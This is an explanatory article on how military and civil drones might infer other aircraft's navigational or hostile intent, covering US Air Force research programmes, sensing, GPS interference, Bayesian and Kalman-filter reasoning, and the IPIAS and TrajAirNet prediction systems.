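# Military drones that infer the intent of other aircraft: how it works and what can go wrong in crowded airspace

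## What "intent" means in the air, and what the US Air Force asked for

In aviation, intent recognition means trying to work out what the pilot of another aircraft plans to do next. The evidence is how the aircraft moves, what its pilot says on the radio, and what pilots usually do in that place. Human pilots make these judgements constantly near airports, and armed forces would like drones to make them too. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Either a person flies it remotely or its own software does.

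"Intent" has two meanings in this research. Navigational intent is where a pilot plans to fly next, such as which runway to land on. Hostile intent is the aim of attacking. Readers can easily mistake research on one for research on the other, and a widely reported American effort from 2010 concerned only navigation.

### The 2010 announcement

In June 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, invited research proposals through a broad agency announcement titled *Autonomous Control of UAS Ground Operations in the Terminal Area* (BAA-10-05-PKV). A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is a drone and the equipment that controls it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force researchers eye ways of enabling unmanned aircraft to operate* (2010), the laboratory wanted drones to work alongside piloted aircraft at congested airports, a goal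 it summed up as "same base, same time, same tempo".

The slogan was a few years old by then. FlightGlobal had reported an earlier laboratory project with the same aim and about $500,000 in funding for work up to the end of 2008. At that time the Air Force mostly kept drones in "sterile" corridors, empty of other traffic, which is safe but slow. In their 2012 conference paper, *Intelligent Pilot Intent Analysis System Using Artificial Intelligence Techniques*, Stottler, Schwartz and Jensen wrote that drone missions severely reduced the pace of operations. Bonnie Schwartz was also the laboratory's technical contact for the 2010 announcement, so the paper is a fair guide to what the laboratory had in mind.

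The announcement set out five technical challenges:

- **Communication-based response.** The drone should acknowledge and carry out a controller's commands as quickly as a piloted aircraft would, and ask again when an instruction is unclear or seems wrong.
- **Navigation and collision avoidance.** It should move in ways that controllers and pilots find familiar, without extensive surveys of the airfield or changes to its infrastructure.
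- **Intent of other aircraft.** It should work out what nearby aircraft are about to do from its own sensors and from knowledge of how airfields normally run. Logging the radio traffic was one suggested means.
- **Integrity management.** It should check whether its own systems and data are sound.
- **Sensors.** Bidders should favour equipment that drones already carried, or that designers were already considering for avoiding other aircraft.

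AFRL's request focused on ground operations. It planned to award two first-phase contracts of about $500,000 each to design an architecture, then about $4 million to a single contractor for the remaining three years. That contractor would write the algorithms, run simulations and ground tests, and finish with a demonstration in which a drone travelled from its parking place to the runway and received clearance for take-off, but did not take off. Along the way it would face changed routes, obstacles, and wrong, conflicting or misunderstood commands. The other aircraft could be real or simulated.

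The laboratory wanted to prevent collisions between drones and commercial or general-aviation aircraft on ordinary flights. It did not ask for drones that could judge whether another aircraft was hostile.

That same summer AFRL sought an algorithm solely to infer intent. Popular Science's *Air Force Wants Drones That Can Sense Other Airplanes’ Intent* described drones that would study airfield maps, draw on air traffic control data and watch other aircraft through cameras. Ideally the algorithm would need "no more a priori information than a human pilot". This looks like a separate and smaller effort. Popular Science's *With New Software, Drones Get Closer to Thinking Like Pilots* (2011) reported that Stottler Henke Associates, a Californian artificial intelligence company, won $100,000 for it. That is a fifth of the value of a first-phase contract under the June announcement.

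Ackerman (2011), in *This Man Is Not an Agent of Self-Aware Killer Drones*, asked the company's founder, Dick Stottler, about killer robots and concluded that the work covered take-off and landing and would not teach a drone to fire missiles. But Stottler's proposal had described the algorithms as "directly applicable to finding terrorists and smugglers", although the Air Force project did not use them that way. The technique could be applied to either kind of intent, depending on what the customer wanted.

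The June programme appears to have produced hardware. Stottler Henke's *Intelligent Pilot Intent Analysis System (IPIAS)*, an undated company page, describes the intent software as being integrated with ACUGOTA, a Northrop Grumman drone control system whose name matches the initials of the 2010 programme's title. An undated video on Military.com, *ACUGOTA*, shows a Northrop Grumman demonstration system for moving drones around air bases. The laboratory was still working on the subject in 2016, when AFRL's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Airspace Integration Closed BAA with Calls* listed "Autonomous Control of UAS Ground Operations" under a later call for research.

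### The 2022 request

In May 2022 AFRL went back to industry with a broader request for information that covered a whole flight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force researchers eye ways to enable autonomous unmanned aircraft operations* (2022). A drone would start up, taxi, take off, join a formation, cruise, approach, land, taxi in and shut down with little help from a pilot or ground controller. It would do this at large and medium-sized airports, using their existing infrastructure.

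Twelve years after the first announcement, AFRL still had many open questions. It wanted to know what automation existed and where the gaps were, which sensors a drone would need, and how a drone could receive and act on a controller's commands. It asked whether ADS-B, a radio broadcast in which an aircraft reports its own identity, position and velocity, could maintain separation between aircraft from start-up to shutdown. It also asked how one operator might oversee several drones. In the questions that the magazine listed, AFRL no longer asked about intent by name, but included it in a broader question about technology for avoiding obstacles and other aircraft.

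A request for information does not commit the government to buying anything, and it is unclear whether a dedicated programme followed this one, but related work did. In September 2022 AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, asked industry for information ahead of a planned programme, Autonomy Prime, which AFRL (2022) described as a way to speed up military adoption of autonomy. *AFWERX Autonomy Prime, Xwing partner for autonomous flight demonstration* (Clouse, 2024) reported that Xwing, one of the programme's partners, flew a Cessna 208B cargo aircraft on a logistics mission in California in January 2024. Xwing's system taxis, takes off, avoids obstacles and lands without human input. During a wider exercise the company flew more than 2,800 autonomous miles to military bases and civilian airports, according to AFRL's *AFWERX Autonomy Prime partners demonstrate autonomous flight capabilities*.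 By May 2026 a Northrop Grumman drone fighter prototype had also taxied autonomously, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-48A Talon Blue Completes Autonomous Taxi Tests* (2026).

These demonstrations are progress towards the 2010 goal of shared airfields, but they are weaker evidence that drones can infer intent. This is because an aircraft can follow a cleared route, and stop when something blocks it, without estimating what another pilot is planning.

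### The terminal area

The terminal area is an airfield and the airspace around it, where aircraft taxi, take off, queue and land. A cruising airliner holds its heading for minutes at a time, so a straight line drawn ahead of it is a good forecast of its path. In the terminal area, aircraft fly low and close together, turn often and converge on the same runway, so a straight-line forecast can be wrong within seconds.

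At an airport with a control tower, controllers direct aircraft by radio. A ground controller handles movement between the parking stands and the runway, and a tower controller decides which aircraft may use the runway and in what order. Stottler and Schwartz (2012), in *Intelligent Pilot Intent Analysis System (IPIAS) using Artificial Intelligence Techniques*, give examples from San Jose International Airport in California. The pilot of a Southwest flight asks the ground controller for permission to push back from gate 23, and gets it. When the pilot is ready to taxi, the controller assigns runway 30 Right and a route along taxiways Foxtrot and Yankee, which the pilot repeats back. Later, the tower controller clears the aircraft for take-off on a different channel, and the pilot repeats the clearance.

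The repetition is meant to catch misunderstandings, but it also lets anyone listening hear twice where the aircraft is going. Human pilots use this information to keep what Stottler and colleagues call a mental database of the other aircraft, their locations and the commands they have received. They combine it with their knowledge of airfield procedure to predict what each aircraft will do.

Many airfields are non-towered, meaning they have no active control tower, and pilots coordinate by announcing their own moves on a shared frequency. Stottler and Schwartz point out that most municipal airports have no air traffic control, and that smaller airports are less structured and host student pilots, who practise landing and taking off again without stopping. A prediction method that depends on a controller's instructions would have little information to use there.

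The traffic pattern keeps order at such airfields. It is a rectangular circuit that pilots fly beside the runway when they land by eye, usually about 1,000 feet above the ground. An arriving pilot typically flies the downwind leg, parallel to the runway and opposite to the direction of landing. The pilot then turns 90 degrees onto the base leg, which runs towards the runway's extended centreline, and 90 degrees again onto final approach, lined up to land. The turns are normally to the left. Where two runways lie side by side, traffic for the right-hand one commonly turns right instead, so the two circuits stay on opposite sides of the field.

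An aircraft's place in the pattern is therefore a much better guide than its heading to where it will be a minute later. On the downwind leg, for example, an aircraft flies opposite to its landing direction, so a straight line drawn ahead of it continues past the runway.

### Motion, path, purpose and capability

Discussions of "intent" often mix up five things that a drone or a person might want to know about another aircraft. Suppose a fighter jet is ten kilometres south of an airfield and flying north.

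Suppose a jet is flying toward an airfield. Software measures its present motion by combining successive sensor reports into a track, the jet's estimated position and velocity over time. The software calculates the predicted path from the track, most simply by extending the current speed and heading. Navigational intent is the pilot's plan, which might be to join the pattern and land or to pass overhead. Hostile intent is the pilot's purpose to do harm, for example by bombing the airfield. In rules of engagement, the orders that tell armed forces when they may shoot, hostile intent has a narrower meaning, a threat of the imminent use of force. Capability to attack depends on what weapons the jet carries and how far they reach.

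Knowing one of these is not enough to determine the others. A pilot may intend to land on the left runway but line up with the right one by mistake, so a system that correctly inferred the pilot's navigational intent would predict the wrong path. A fighter returning with unused missiles has the capability to attack its own base, but its pilot has no wish to. A hijacked airliner carries no weapons, but the person at the controls may mean to kill everyone on board and many on the ground. Two jets could fly identical tracks towards the same airfield, one to land and the other to bomb it, and position measurements could not distinguish them until their tracks diverged.

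The two kinds of intent also differ in how willingly pilots reveal them. A pilot joining the traffic pattern announces the plan so that everyone nearby knows it, while an attacker has good reason to conceal any intentions. Methods that work well on cooperative traffic may therefore lose most of their evidence when used against an opponent.

Military research on inferring hostile intent began long before the 2010 announcement. *Plan Recognition for Airborne Tactical Decision Making*, a 1986 paper on work at the US Naval Air Development Center, described a prototype to help commanders interpret and predict the activities of enemy platforms. Plan recognition means inferring the plan behind a series of observed actions. *Intelligent UAS Sense-and-Avoid Utilizing Global Constraints* applies it to civilian airspace. It predicts where nearby aircraft will go, based on their type, transponder code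 and radio calls, along with local routes, terrain and weather.

Procurement language does not always make clear which kind of intent is meant. Mönch's *SBIR Solicitation Requires February Response* describes a US request for a tripod-mounted system to find drones and "determine the intent and threat level" of each, which plainly means hostile intent. The meaning is less clear in ATAC's *HAILS SBIR*, which describes software for the US Navy that learns the usual air corridors from ADS-B data and flags unusual behaviour "in support of determining aircraft intent". An aircraft outside its usual corridor might be avoiding a storm, lost, or scouting a target, so an anomaly is a reason to look more closely but does not establish either kind of intent.

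### The parallel-runway problem

Popular Science reported an example from the Air Force's request for an intent algorithm. Two aircraft landing on parallel runways appear to be on a collision course until they bank towards their runways. A drone that does not predict the turn will treat this ordinary traffic as a threat.

In an invented but plausible example, the two runway centrelines are 1 kilometre apart. A drone is on the base leg for one runway and a piloted aircraft is on the base leg for the other, flying straight at each other. Each is 1 kilometre short of its own centreline, which leaves 3 kilometres between them, and each flies at 50 metres per second. If both held their course and speed, they would meet head-on in 30 seconds. In a normal landing, though, each turns onto its own centreline after about 20 seconds, and they descend side by side, 1 kilometre apart.

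If the software assumed that other aircraft would continue in a straight line, the drone would abandon a normal landing whenever traffic approached from the other side. Assuming that they would always turn would create a different danger, because pilots occasionally overshoot and fly through the centreline. If the drone has already turned onto its own final approach when this happens, the other aircraft will cross the kilometre between the runways in 20 seconds.

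The aircraft's track fits "will turn" and "will overshoot" equally well until the point where the turn should begin. Better radar would not help, because both explanations predict the same positions up to that point. The drone can distinguish them only by using context from the airfield map, the clearance heard on the radio, and the habits of pilots at that field.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine context with observation. It starts from the probability of an explanation before the new evidence, called the prior, and multiplies it by the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. Dividing by the total for all the explanations under consideration gives the updated probability. Let O stand for "the pilot will overshoot", T for "the pilot will turn onto the runway", and L for "the aircraft is late in starting its turn". Then:

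P(O | L) = P(L | O) × P(O) / [P(L | O) × P(O) + P(L | T) × P(T)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(O | L) is the probability of an overshoot given a late turn.

Suppose, again purely for illustration, that 2% of pilots overshoot. Before the turn point the observed track is equally probable under O and T, so the two likelihoods cancel and the estimate stays at 2%, however long the drone watches. Then the turn point passes and the aircraft flies straight on. Say that a late turn has a probability of 0.9 if the pilot is going to overshoot and 0.05 otherwise, since some pilots are merely slow. The rule gives:

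P(O | L) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

Of 1,000 arrivals, 20 will overshoot, and 18 of those will turn late. The other 980 will land normally, but 49 of them will also turn late. That makes 67 aircraft that turn late, 18 of which overshoot. A late turn therefore raises the probability of an overshoot from 2% to about 27%, but nearly three out of four aircraft that turn late still land normally.

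The answer depends heavily on the prior, which in turn depends on context. If the drone has heard the controller assign the other runway and the pilot repeat it correctly, the prior might be 0.2%, and the same late turn would raise it only to about 3%. With an inexperienced pilot and a strong wind pushing the aircraft towards the centreline, the prior might be 10%, and the result would be about 67%. Both figures hold the other two inputs fixed, which overstates the second result because wind makes harmless late turns more common too. Stottler and colleagues' design keeps several possible paths for an aircraft until its movement distinguishes between them.

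The same formula works with "hostile" and "harmless" in place of "overshoot" and "turn", but its inputs are much harder to estimate. An airfield can record thousands of landings and count the late turns, whereas attacks are rare and the attacker can partly control the evidence. If an attacker copies an airliner's route, speed and altitude closely enough, the observed track is about equally probable under both explanations. The likelihoods then cancel, as they did before the turn point, and the estimate stays near the prior.

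## What a drone can sense about the aircraft around it

The overshoot example assumed that the drone knew where the other aircraft was and where it should turn. A real drone has to work this out from sources that are each incomplete. Radar and cameras work on any aircraft within range, even if its pilot doesn't cooperate. Transponders and radio calls provide more information, such as identity and plans, but only if the other aircraft transmits.

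### Radar and cameras

A radar sends radio pulses and times the echoes. The delay gives the distance, the direction of the beam gives the bearing, and the change in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the aircraft is approaching or receding. Airport surveillance radars typically reach about 100 kilometres and sweep the sky about every five seconds, during which a light aircraft moves some 250 metres. Radars small enough for a drone usually refresh at least once a second, but they detect a light aircraft only within a few kilometres. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the transmitted power if nothing else changes. Coverage also has gaps. Sagetech, an American avionics company, tested a drone whose two small radar panels covered about 120 degrees to either side of the nose, leaving the rear third of the circle uncovered.

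Near the ground, echoes from terrain, buildings and vehicles, known as clutter, can swamp those from aircraft. Many radars remove clutter by discarding echoes that show no movement towards or away from the antenna, but this can also remove a hovering helicopter or an aircraft flying straight across the beam. A second viewpoint helps. Reliable Robotics, for example, combined a ground radar with onboard equipment when it tested an optionally crewed Cessna cargo aircraft. A basic radar echo does not include the aircraft's identity.

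Cameras are light and measure direction well, but they must estimate distance from how large an aircraft looks. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) flew a six-camera system that weighs 1.6 kilograms and searches for aircraft eight times a second. They calculated that an aircraft must span about 14 pixels before the software can track it reliably. A six-rotor drone reaches that size at 287 metres and a small fixed-wing one at 525 metres, which gives 13 to 14 seconds of warning at the speeds they flew.

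ViSafe kept a safe distance in all six flights against intruders above the horizon but came too close in four of the six against intruders below it. In the team's 12,000 simulated encounters, it failed 10% of the time when the intruder was above the horizon and 91% of the time when it was below. An aircraft stands out against the sky but is easy to lose against trees and buildings, which is a problem at an airfield, where much of the traffic is low.

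Infrared cameras detect heat, so they work in the dark, but cloud and heavy rain block them. Night-vision goggles amplify faint light. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined them after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. According to its report, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), goggles reveal aircraft above the horizon from more than 14 nautical miles (26 kilometres) away, but city lights make it harder to detect those at or below it. Wearers also find it hard to judge another aircraft's distance, type and orientation.

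### Transponders and ADS-B

A transponder is a radio that replies automatically when a radar or another aircraft interrogates it. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the reply carries identity and altitude, and its delay gives the distance. The bearing is less accurate because the equipment estimates it from small differences in the signal at the antenna. Airliners' collision-avoidance equipment interrogates other aircraft every five seconds, or every second when the threat is greater. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) gives one set of requirements for a drone, which include detecting aircraft with transponders at 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres), at least once a second on average.

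An aircraft with ADS-B finds its own position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it about twice a second, without being interrogated. At high altitude, a receiver can pick up the broadcast from more than 200 kilometres away, but hills and buildings block it near the ground.

An aircraft may be missing from ADS-B for many harmless reasons. Gliders and ultralights may not carry a transponder. Péter Bauer, a researcher at the Hungarian institute HUN-REN SZTAKI, told the newspaper Magyar Nemzet that drones increasingly meet light aircraft and other drones that have no transmitter and are invisible to air traffic control. American rules require ADS-B above 10,000 feet and around busier airports, but not at many small airfields. They also exempt military aircraft on sensitive missions.

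The Army helicopter in the Washington collision had such an exemption. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reported that the crew had still selected a transponder mode that should have broadcast ADS-B. Incorrect settings stopped the broadcast, and investigators found no record of one since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023. A broken solder joint also made it transmit the wrong aircraft address. The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident, because radar was still tracking the helicopter and the airliner could not receive ADS-B. But a drone that relied only on ADS-B would not have detected the helicopter.

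Other military aircraft appear to fly with their transponders off by choice. In December 2025, a JetBlue airliner leaving Curaçao stopped its climb to avoid a US Air Force tanker. The pilot told controllers that the tanker's transponder was off, according to Fortune (2025). In ABC News' *JetBlue pilot narrowly avoids 'midair collision' with Air Force plane near Venezuela* (2025), the pilot can be heard saying that the tanker was within five miles and at the same altitude.

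### Jammed and false positions

ADS-B passes on any error in the sender's satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the aircraft can't use them to calculate its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the aircraft calculates a false position and may broadcast it. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes cockpit maps that show an aircraft miles from its actual path, and cites an estimate that interference affects about 900 flights a day.

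*GNSS RFI A Manufacturers' Perspective* (Murphy, 2026) reports Boeing's measurements from monitors on 886 Boeing airliners, nearly all of them 777s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the monitors recorded a GPS event on 90,532 of 305,510 flights, or about 30%. Of the affected flights, 72% lost the signal and 19% had position errors, so roughly one in 18 of all flights had a wrong position at some point.

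The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has a lower estimate of 59 signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022 (Business Today, 2025). Boeing's figure is probably higher because many 777s fly long routes past conflict zones, and because the two organisations count different things. IATA (2026) found that reports of spoofing rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, while reports of jamming rose 67%. In Latvia, the growth in interference has at least paused. bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026) gives 26 cases in 2022, 1,276 in 2025, and 510 in the first five months of 2026, slightly fewer than in the same months of 2025.

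Interference also reaches busy terminal areas. On 9 November 2026 it disrupted satellite-based approaches to Amsterdam's Schiphol airport for about 20 minutes. Estimates of aircraft affected range from about 50, in IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026), to about 80, in UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026). Seven flights bound for Schiphol had navigation problems, and all landed safely with controllers' help.

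A drone in the same situation could lose track of its own position as well as the positions of others. Its radar or camera would still show the distance and direction of a nearby aircraft, which is enough to avoid it. To work out navigational intent, the drone also has to use its own position to place the aircraft on a map. In the parallel-runway example, an error of 1 kilometre would make an aircraft on one runway's centreline appear to be on the other's.

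Attackers can also forge ADS-B messages. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that the messages have no encryption or authentication, so someone with an inexpensive radio can broadcast fake aircraft or flood the frequency. Sudden changes are easier to catch than gradual ones. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) describes a way to detect satellite-navigation interference by looking for abrupt jumps in reported positions. That method is less suited to the attacks in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025), in which a forger changes altitude or latitude a little at a time.

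An independent measurement is a better defence. Before relying on ADS-B, collision-avoidance equipment has to check it by interrogating the aircraft's transponder, as Katz and colleagues note. The delay of the reply gives a distance that does not depend on satellites.

### IFF and radar emissions

Military aircraft also use a check called identification friend or foe, or IFF. An interrogator sends a coded challenge, and a transponder loaded with the current secret key returns the right answer within a fraction of a second. With a powerful interrogator, this works at 100 kilometres or more, and the operator can repeat it on each radar sweep. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, because anyone without the key should not be able to produce one.

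IFF can sort aircraft into "friend" and "unknown", but it can't identify an enemy, because an aircraft may fail to give a valid answer for many reasons. Enemy aircraft give no valid answer, but neither do airliners, which don't have the key. A friendly aircraft may have a faulty transponder, an expired key, or an antenna blocked by its own wing during a turn. Its pilot may also have switched the equipment off to avoid detection. Equipment faults can last a long time. The Washington helicopter's transponder had apparently failed to broadcast ADS-B for 21 months.

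A drone can also carry a passive receiver that picks up other aircraft's radars. It measures each signal's direction, frequency and pulse pattern, which can be compared with a library of known radars to suggest what kind of aircraft is carrying the radar. The signal has to travel only one way to reach the receiver, so the receiver can often detect a radar before that radar detects the drone. It gets a new reading each time the beam sweeps past, typically every few seconds. A single receiver measures bearing well but distance poorly, and it detects nothing if the other pilot keeps the radar off. If the beam stops sweeping and stays on the drone, someone is tracking it, but they may be preparing to fire, trying to identify the drone, or practising.

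### Radio calls and stored procedures

Voice radio is the only one of these inputs in which pilots state their plans. It carries for tens of kilometres or more when nothing blocks the signal, but updates are irregular, and a pilot may speak only two or three times during an approach.

Calls also get lost, because a channel can carry only one transmission at a time. Two minutes before the Washington collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the airliner was "circling" to another runway, but that word did not reach them. Seventeen seconds before impact, the controller told them to pass behind the airliner, but someone on the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the key words. The helicopter and the airliner were also on different frequencies, so neither crew could hear the other, and a drone listening to only one frequency would have missed the other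 crew's calls.

A drone can compare these measurements with stored maps and procedures. *Intelligent UAS Sense-and-Avoid Utilizing Global Constraints* describes a database of traffic patterns, approaches and airways near Sacramento, California, which NASA researchers entered by hand for a small test area. Each leg has a start, an end, altitudes, a heading and limits on how far an aircraft may stray and still count as following it. A database like this covers only the places someone has entered and is only as current as its last revision. It also describes what pilots normally do, which may differ from what a particular pilot is doing.

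### From separate reports to one track

Software has to join the reports about the same aircraft into a track. The usual method is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the aircraft should be, matches a new report to that prediction, and corrects the estimate.

Suppose a track puts an aircraft 2,000 metres away and closing at 50 metres per second. One second later it should be 1,950 metres away. The radar reports an aircraft at 1,970 metres, which is close enough for ordinary error to explain the difference, so the software treats it as the same aircraft. It then moves the estimate part of the way towards the report:

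new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction)

The weight K depends on the typical errors of the prediction and the radar. It is the square of the prediction's error divided by the sum of the squares of both errors. If the prediction is typically off by 10 metres and the radar by 20, K is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 1,954 metres. The software adjusts its speed estimate in a similar way and repeats the cycle with the next report. Kapoor and colleagues ran separate filters for direction and distance because their camera's noisy distance estimates were making the direction estimates less accurate.

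Matching can fail when two aircraft pass close together. If they cross at a shallow angle and the radar places them 30 metres apart, with errors of 20 metres, either report could belong to either track. The software may pair them wrongly, and each track then continues smoothly but follows the wrong aircraft. Anything the software had recorded about one aircraft, such as a landing clearance heard on the radio or a friendly IFF reply, is then attributed to the other.

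Transponder identities prevent most swaps between tracks. ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system, uses identity to combine tracks from different sensors, and uses distance when no identity is available. Aircraft that transmit no identity are therefore the easiest to confuse with one another. A wrong identity is also dangerous, and the NTSB warned about the risk of two nearby aircraft transmitting the same address.

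### How much time detection gives

A sensor is useful only if it leaves enough time to act:

spare time = detection range / closing speed − time to track, decide and turn

Suppose a drone and a light aircraft fly straight at each other near an airfield, each at 50 metres per second. ViSafe calculates a reliable range of about 163 times the aircraft's frontal diagonal. That is roughly 1.8 kilometres for an aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, although this figure is extrapolated from much smaller aircraft. The drone needs about 8 seconds to move 150 metres sideways when banked at 30 degrees.

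Suppose a jet-powered drone and another jet each fly at 300 metres per second, and the drone's radar detects the other jet at 100 kilometres. If the other jet's missiles can reach 40 kilometres, the drone must finish turning away before the gap closes by 60 kilometres. A hard turn through 180 degrees takes about 25 seconds. Real radar and missile ranges are mostly secret, so these figures are only illustrative.

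| | Light aircraft near an airfield | Two fast jets |
|---|---|---|
| Usable distance | 1.8 km | 60 km |
| Closing speed | 100 m/s | 600 m/s |
| Time available | 18 s | 100 s |
| Tracking | 3 s | 10 s |
| Deciding | 2 s | 30 s |
| Turning | 8 s | 25 s |
| **Spare time** | **5 s** | **35 s** |

The 5-second margin is easily lost. The drone would be 4 seconds too late if a cluttered background halved its detection range, and 3 seconds too late if a remote pilot took 10 seconds to decide. In *Flight test evaluation of a prototype optical instrument for airborne sense-and-avoid applications*, Minwalla, Thomas and colleagues (2012) wanted cameras to detect light aircraft at 5 to 10 kilometres, which would give 50 to 100 seconds in this example. The Washington collision was similar to the example. The airliner's crew received a traffic alert 19 seconds before impact, when the helicopter was 1.05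 nautical miles (1.9 kilometres) away. They were busy landing and reacted only about a second before the collision.

The jets have more time because radar reaches much farther, but the decision is harder. Someone must judge whether the other jet is hostile, while the drone near the airfield only has to judge whether another aircraft will get in its way. If the radar detects the other jet at 60 kilometres instead of 100, only 33 seconds remain. Tracking and turning take 35 seconds, which leaves no time to decide.

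### Motion and purpose

Better sensors would lengthen these budgets, but they would still measure only what an aircraft does and transmits. In an example from NASA research, an aircraft is flying downwind beside a runway at 1,000 feet. Its pilot is probably about to turn and land if it is descending with its wheels down, and is more likely leaving if it is climbing with its wheels up. Even a drone that measured the aircraft's height, heading and wheel position perfectly would still have to infer the pilot's plan.

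Even what a pilot says may not predict what the aircraft will do. Before the Washington collision, the controller had the helicopter's position and speed on radar, and the helicopter's instructor pilot had twice said that the airliner was in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. The crew almost certainly meant to avoid the airliner, but Homendy reported that they were unaware of the coming collision and that the instructor had probably developed a habit of reporting aircraft in sight before finding them.

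## How software predicts where another pilot is going

Two research systems infer where a pilot intends to fly from radio calls as well as from the aircraft's track. The first, from 2012, uses rules that its designers wrote by hand for an airport with a control tower. The second, from 2025, was trained on recordings from an airport without one. Neither system assesses whether an aircraft is hostile.

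### The 2012 system

Aircraft leaving a towered airport go through much the same steps in the same order every time, with much the same radio calls. The Air Force-funded Intelligent Pilot Intent Analysis System uses this regularity. Stottler and colleagues drew up one procedure graph for departures and another for arrivals. Each graph is a diagram of steps, with arrows from each step to those that can follow it. A departing aircraft checks in, pushes back from the gate, taxis, waits at the runway if necessary, and takes off.

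Most steps begin with a conversation, which has its own diagram, called a dialogue graph. Once the software knows the last call to or from an aircraft, it uses these graphs to narrow down the possible next calls. After a push request, for example, an approval is very likely and a refusal much less likely.

The software recognised each call using grammar fragments, which are short search patterns that each match one piece of the call. A push request had to contain the word "Ground", the aircraft's flight or tail number and some form of "push", in that order, though other words could come between them. The software could therefore recognise "requesting push", "pushing" and "push with Foxtrot" as the same request, and skip a "good afternoon". It could also ignore whole conversations, such as one Stottler and Schwartz quote about whether an arriving crew needed a ride. Pilots and controllers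 also shorten aircraft names, so the software had to identify "Cessna Tango 967 X-Ray", "Cessna 67" and "Cessna 67 X-Ray" as the same aircraft.

A Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities, combines these clues by applying Bayes' rule to them together. The network for a push request accounts for whether the aircraft has reached that step, whether the radios are working, and which words the software found and in what order.

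Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft is at its gate and there is a 50% chance that its next call will be a push request. A call arrives that contains "push", but static has hidden the word "Ground". Say that "push" appears in 95% of push requests and 2% of other calls, and that "Ground" is missing from 10% of push requests and 60% of other calls. If the two clues are independent, the odds that this is a push request are:

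(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.60) ≈ 7.9 to 1

That is a probability of about 89%, even with a word missing. If the aircraft were already taxiing, the starting probability might be only 1%, and the same words would raise it to just 7%.

The software also has to handle gaps left by calls it never received. If a call fits the expected step badly, the software tests it against later steps, assuming it missed one or more calls in between. This explanation becomes less probable with each additional missed call it requires, unless enough time has passed for the aircraft to have completed those steps.

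When the call is a taxi clearance, the software turns the route into a path on a map. "Foxtrot, Yankee" becomes a line along taxiway Foxtrot to where it meets Yankee, then along Yankee. A simulation moves the aircraft along the path, including any queue for the runway, and estimates where it will be and when.

Finally, the software has to match each aircraft heard on the radio to one detected by the drone's sensors. It starts with the aircraft whose positions are most certain, such as those at a gate or cleared for take-off, and pairs each with the sensor report that fits best. This leaves fewer candidates for the harder cases. After first matching an aircraft, the software also stores the height of its tail, which can help tell it apart from another aircraft that later comes close.

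### An ambiguous pushback

Pushback approvals at San Jose usually included a direction, but in the test scenario the controller told Southwest 2989 only that its push was approved. The aircraft could have gone north or south, so the software kept both predicted paths, one of which crossed the path of a taxiing aircraft. Ten seconds later, after about three rounds of sensor reports, Southwest 2989's movement showed that it was going north, and the software dropped the southern path.

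The software took longer to resolve a vague taxi clearance. The controller didn't say where Southwest 581 should cross between two parallel taxiways, and there were six possible crossings. The software drew six paths and deleted each one when the aircraft passed that crossing without turning. The pilot took the last crossing, so the software didn't identify the right path until the aircraft was nearly at the end of its route.

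In both cases the radio call narrowed the possible paths, and sensor data showed which one the aircraft was taking. Until then, a nearby drone would have had to allow for every remaining path.

### What the 2012 test measured

Stottler and colleagues tested a prototype on one 12-minute scenario with 17 aircraft and 11 take-offs and landings. The prototype handled all the dialogue correctly, including a change in the direction of take-off. It rarely matched a sensor report to the wrong aircraft, and it corrected any mismatch within two more sweeps.

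The dialogue came from real conversations, but the prototype received it as text. Some words were missing or unintelligible, as they would be on a real radio, but the rest were always right. The test didn't cover cases where a speech recogniser mistakes one word for another, such as a runway number. The sensors were also simulated, and reported every three seconds with errors of about 1% in position, 5 degrees in heading and 10% in speed and tail height. The test therefore supports the reasoning part of the design, at one airport, for aircraft under a controller's instructions. Stottler and Schwartz planned to move on to real audio, three or four airports, and ground tests with a vehicle standing in for the drone.

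### Learning from recorded flights

About nine in ten American airports have no control tower. Pilots there choose their own moves within the traffic pattern and describe them loosely, which makes it harder to write rules by hand that predict those moves. Researchers have instead trained neural networks on recordings of what pilots did.

One of the first public datasets for predicting where pilots will fly came from Carnegie Mellon University. For *Predicting Like A Pilot* (2021), Patrikar, Moon and colleagues recorded aircraft on 111 days at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, a single-runway field in Pennsylvania. They used the tracks to train TrajAirNet, a neural network that takes 11 seconds of every aircraft's track, along with the wind, and predicts the next 120 seconds.

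TrajAirNet first condenses each track into a list of numbers. It then weighs how much each aircraft should affect its predictions for the others, and generates several possible futures from different random starting points. Its output is a series of accelerations, which the software turns into positions one step at a time:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

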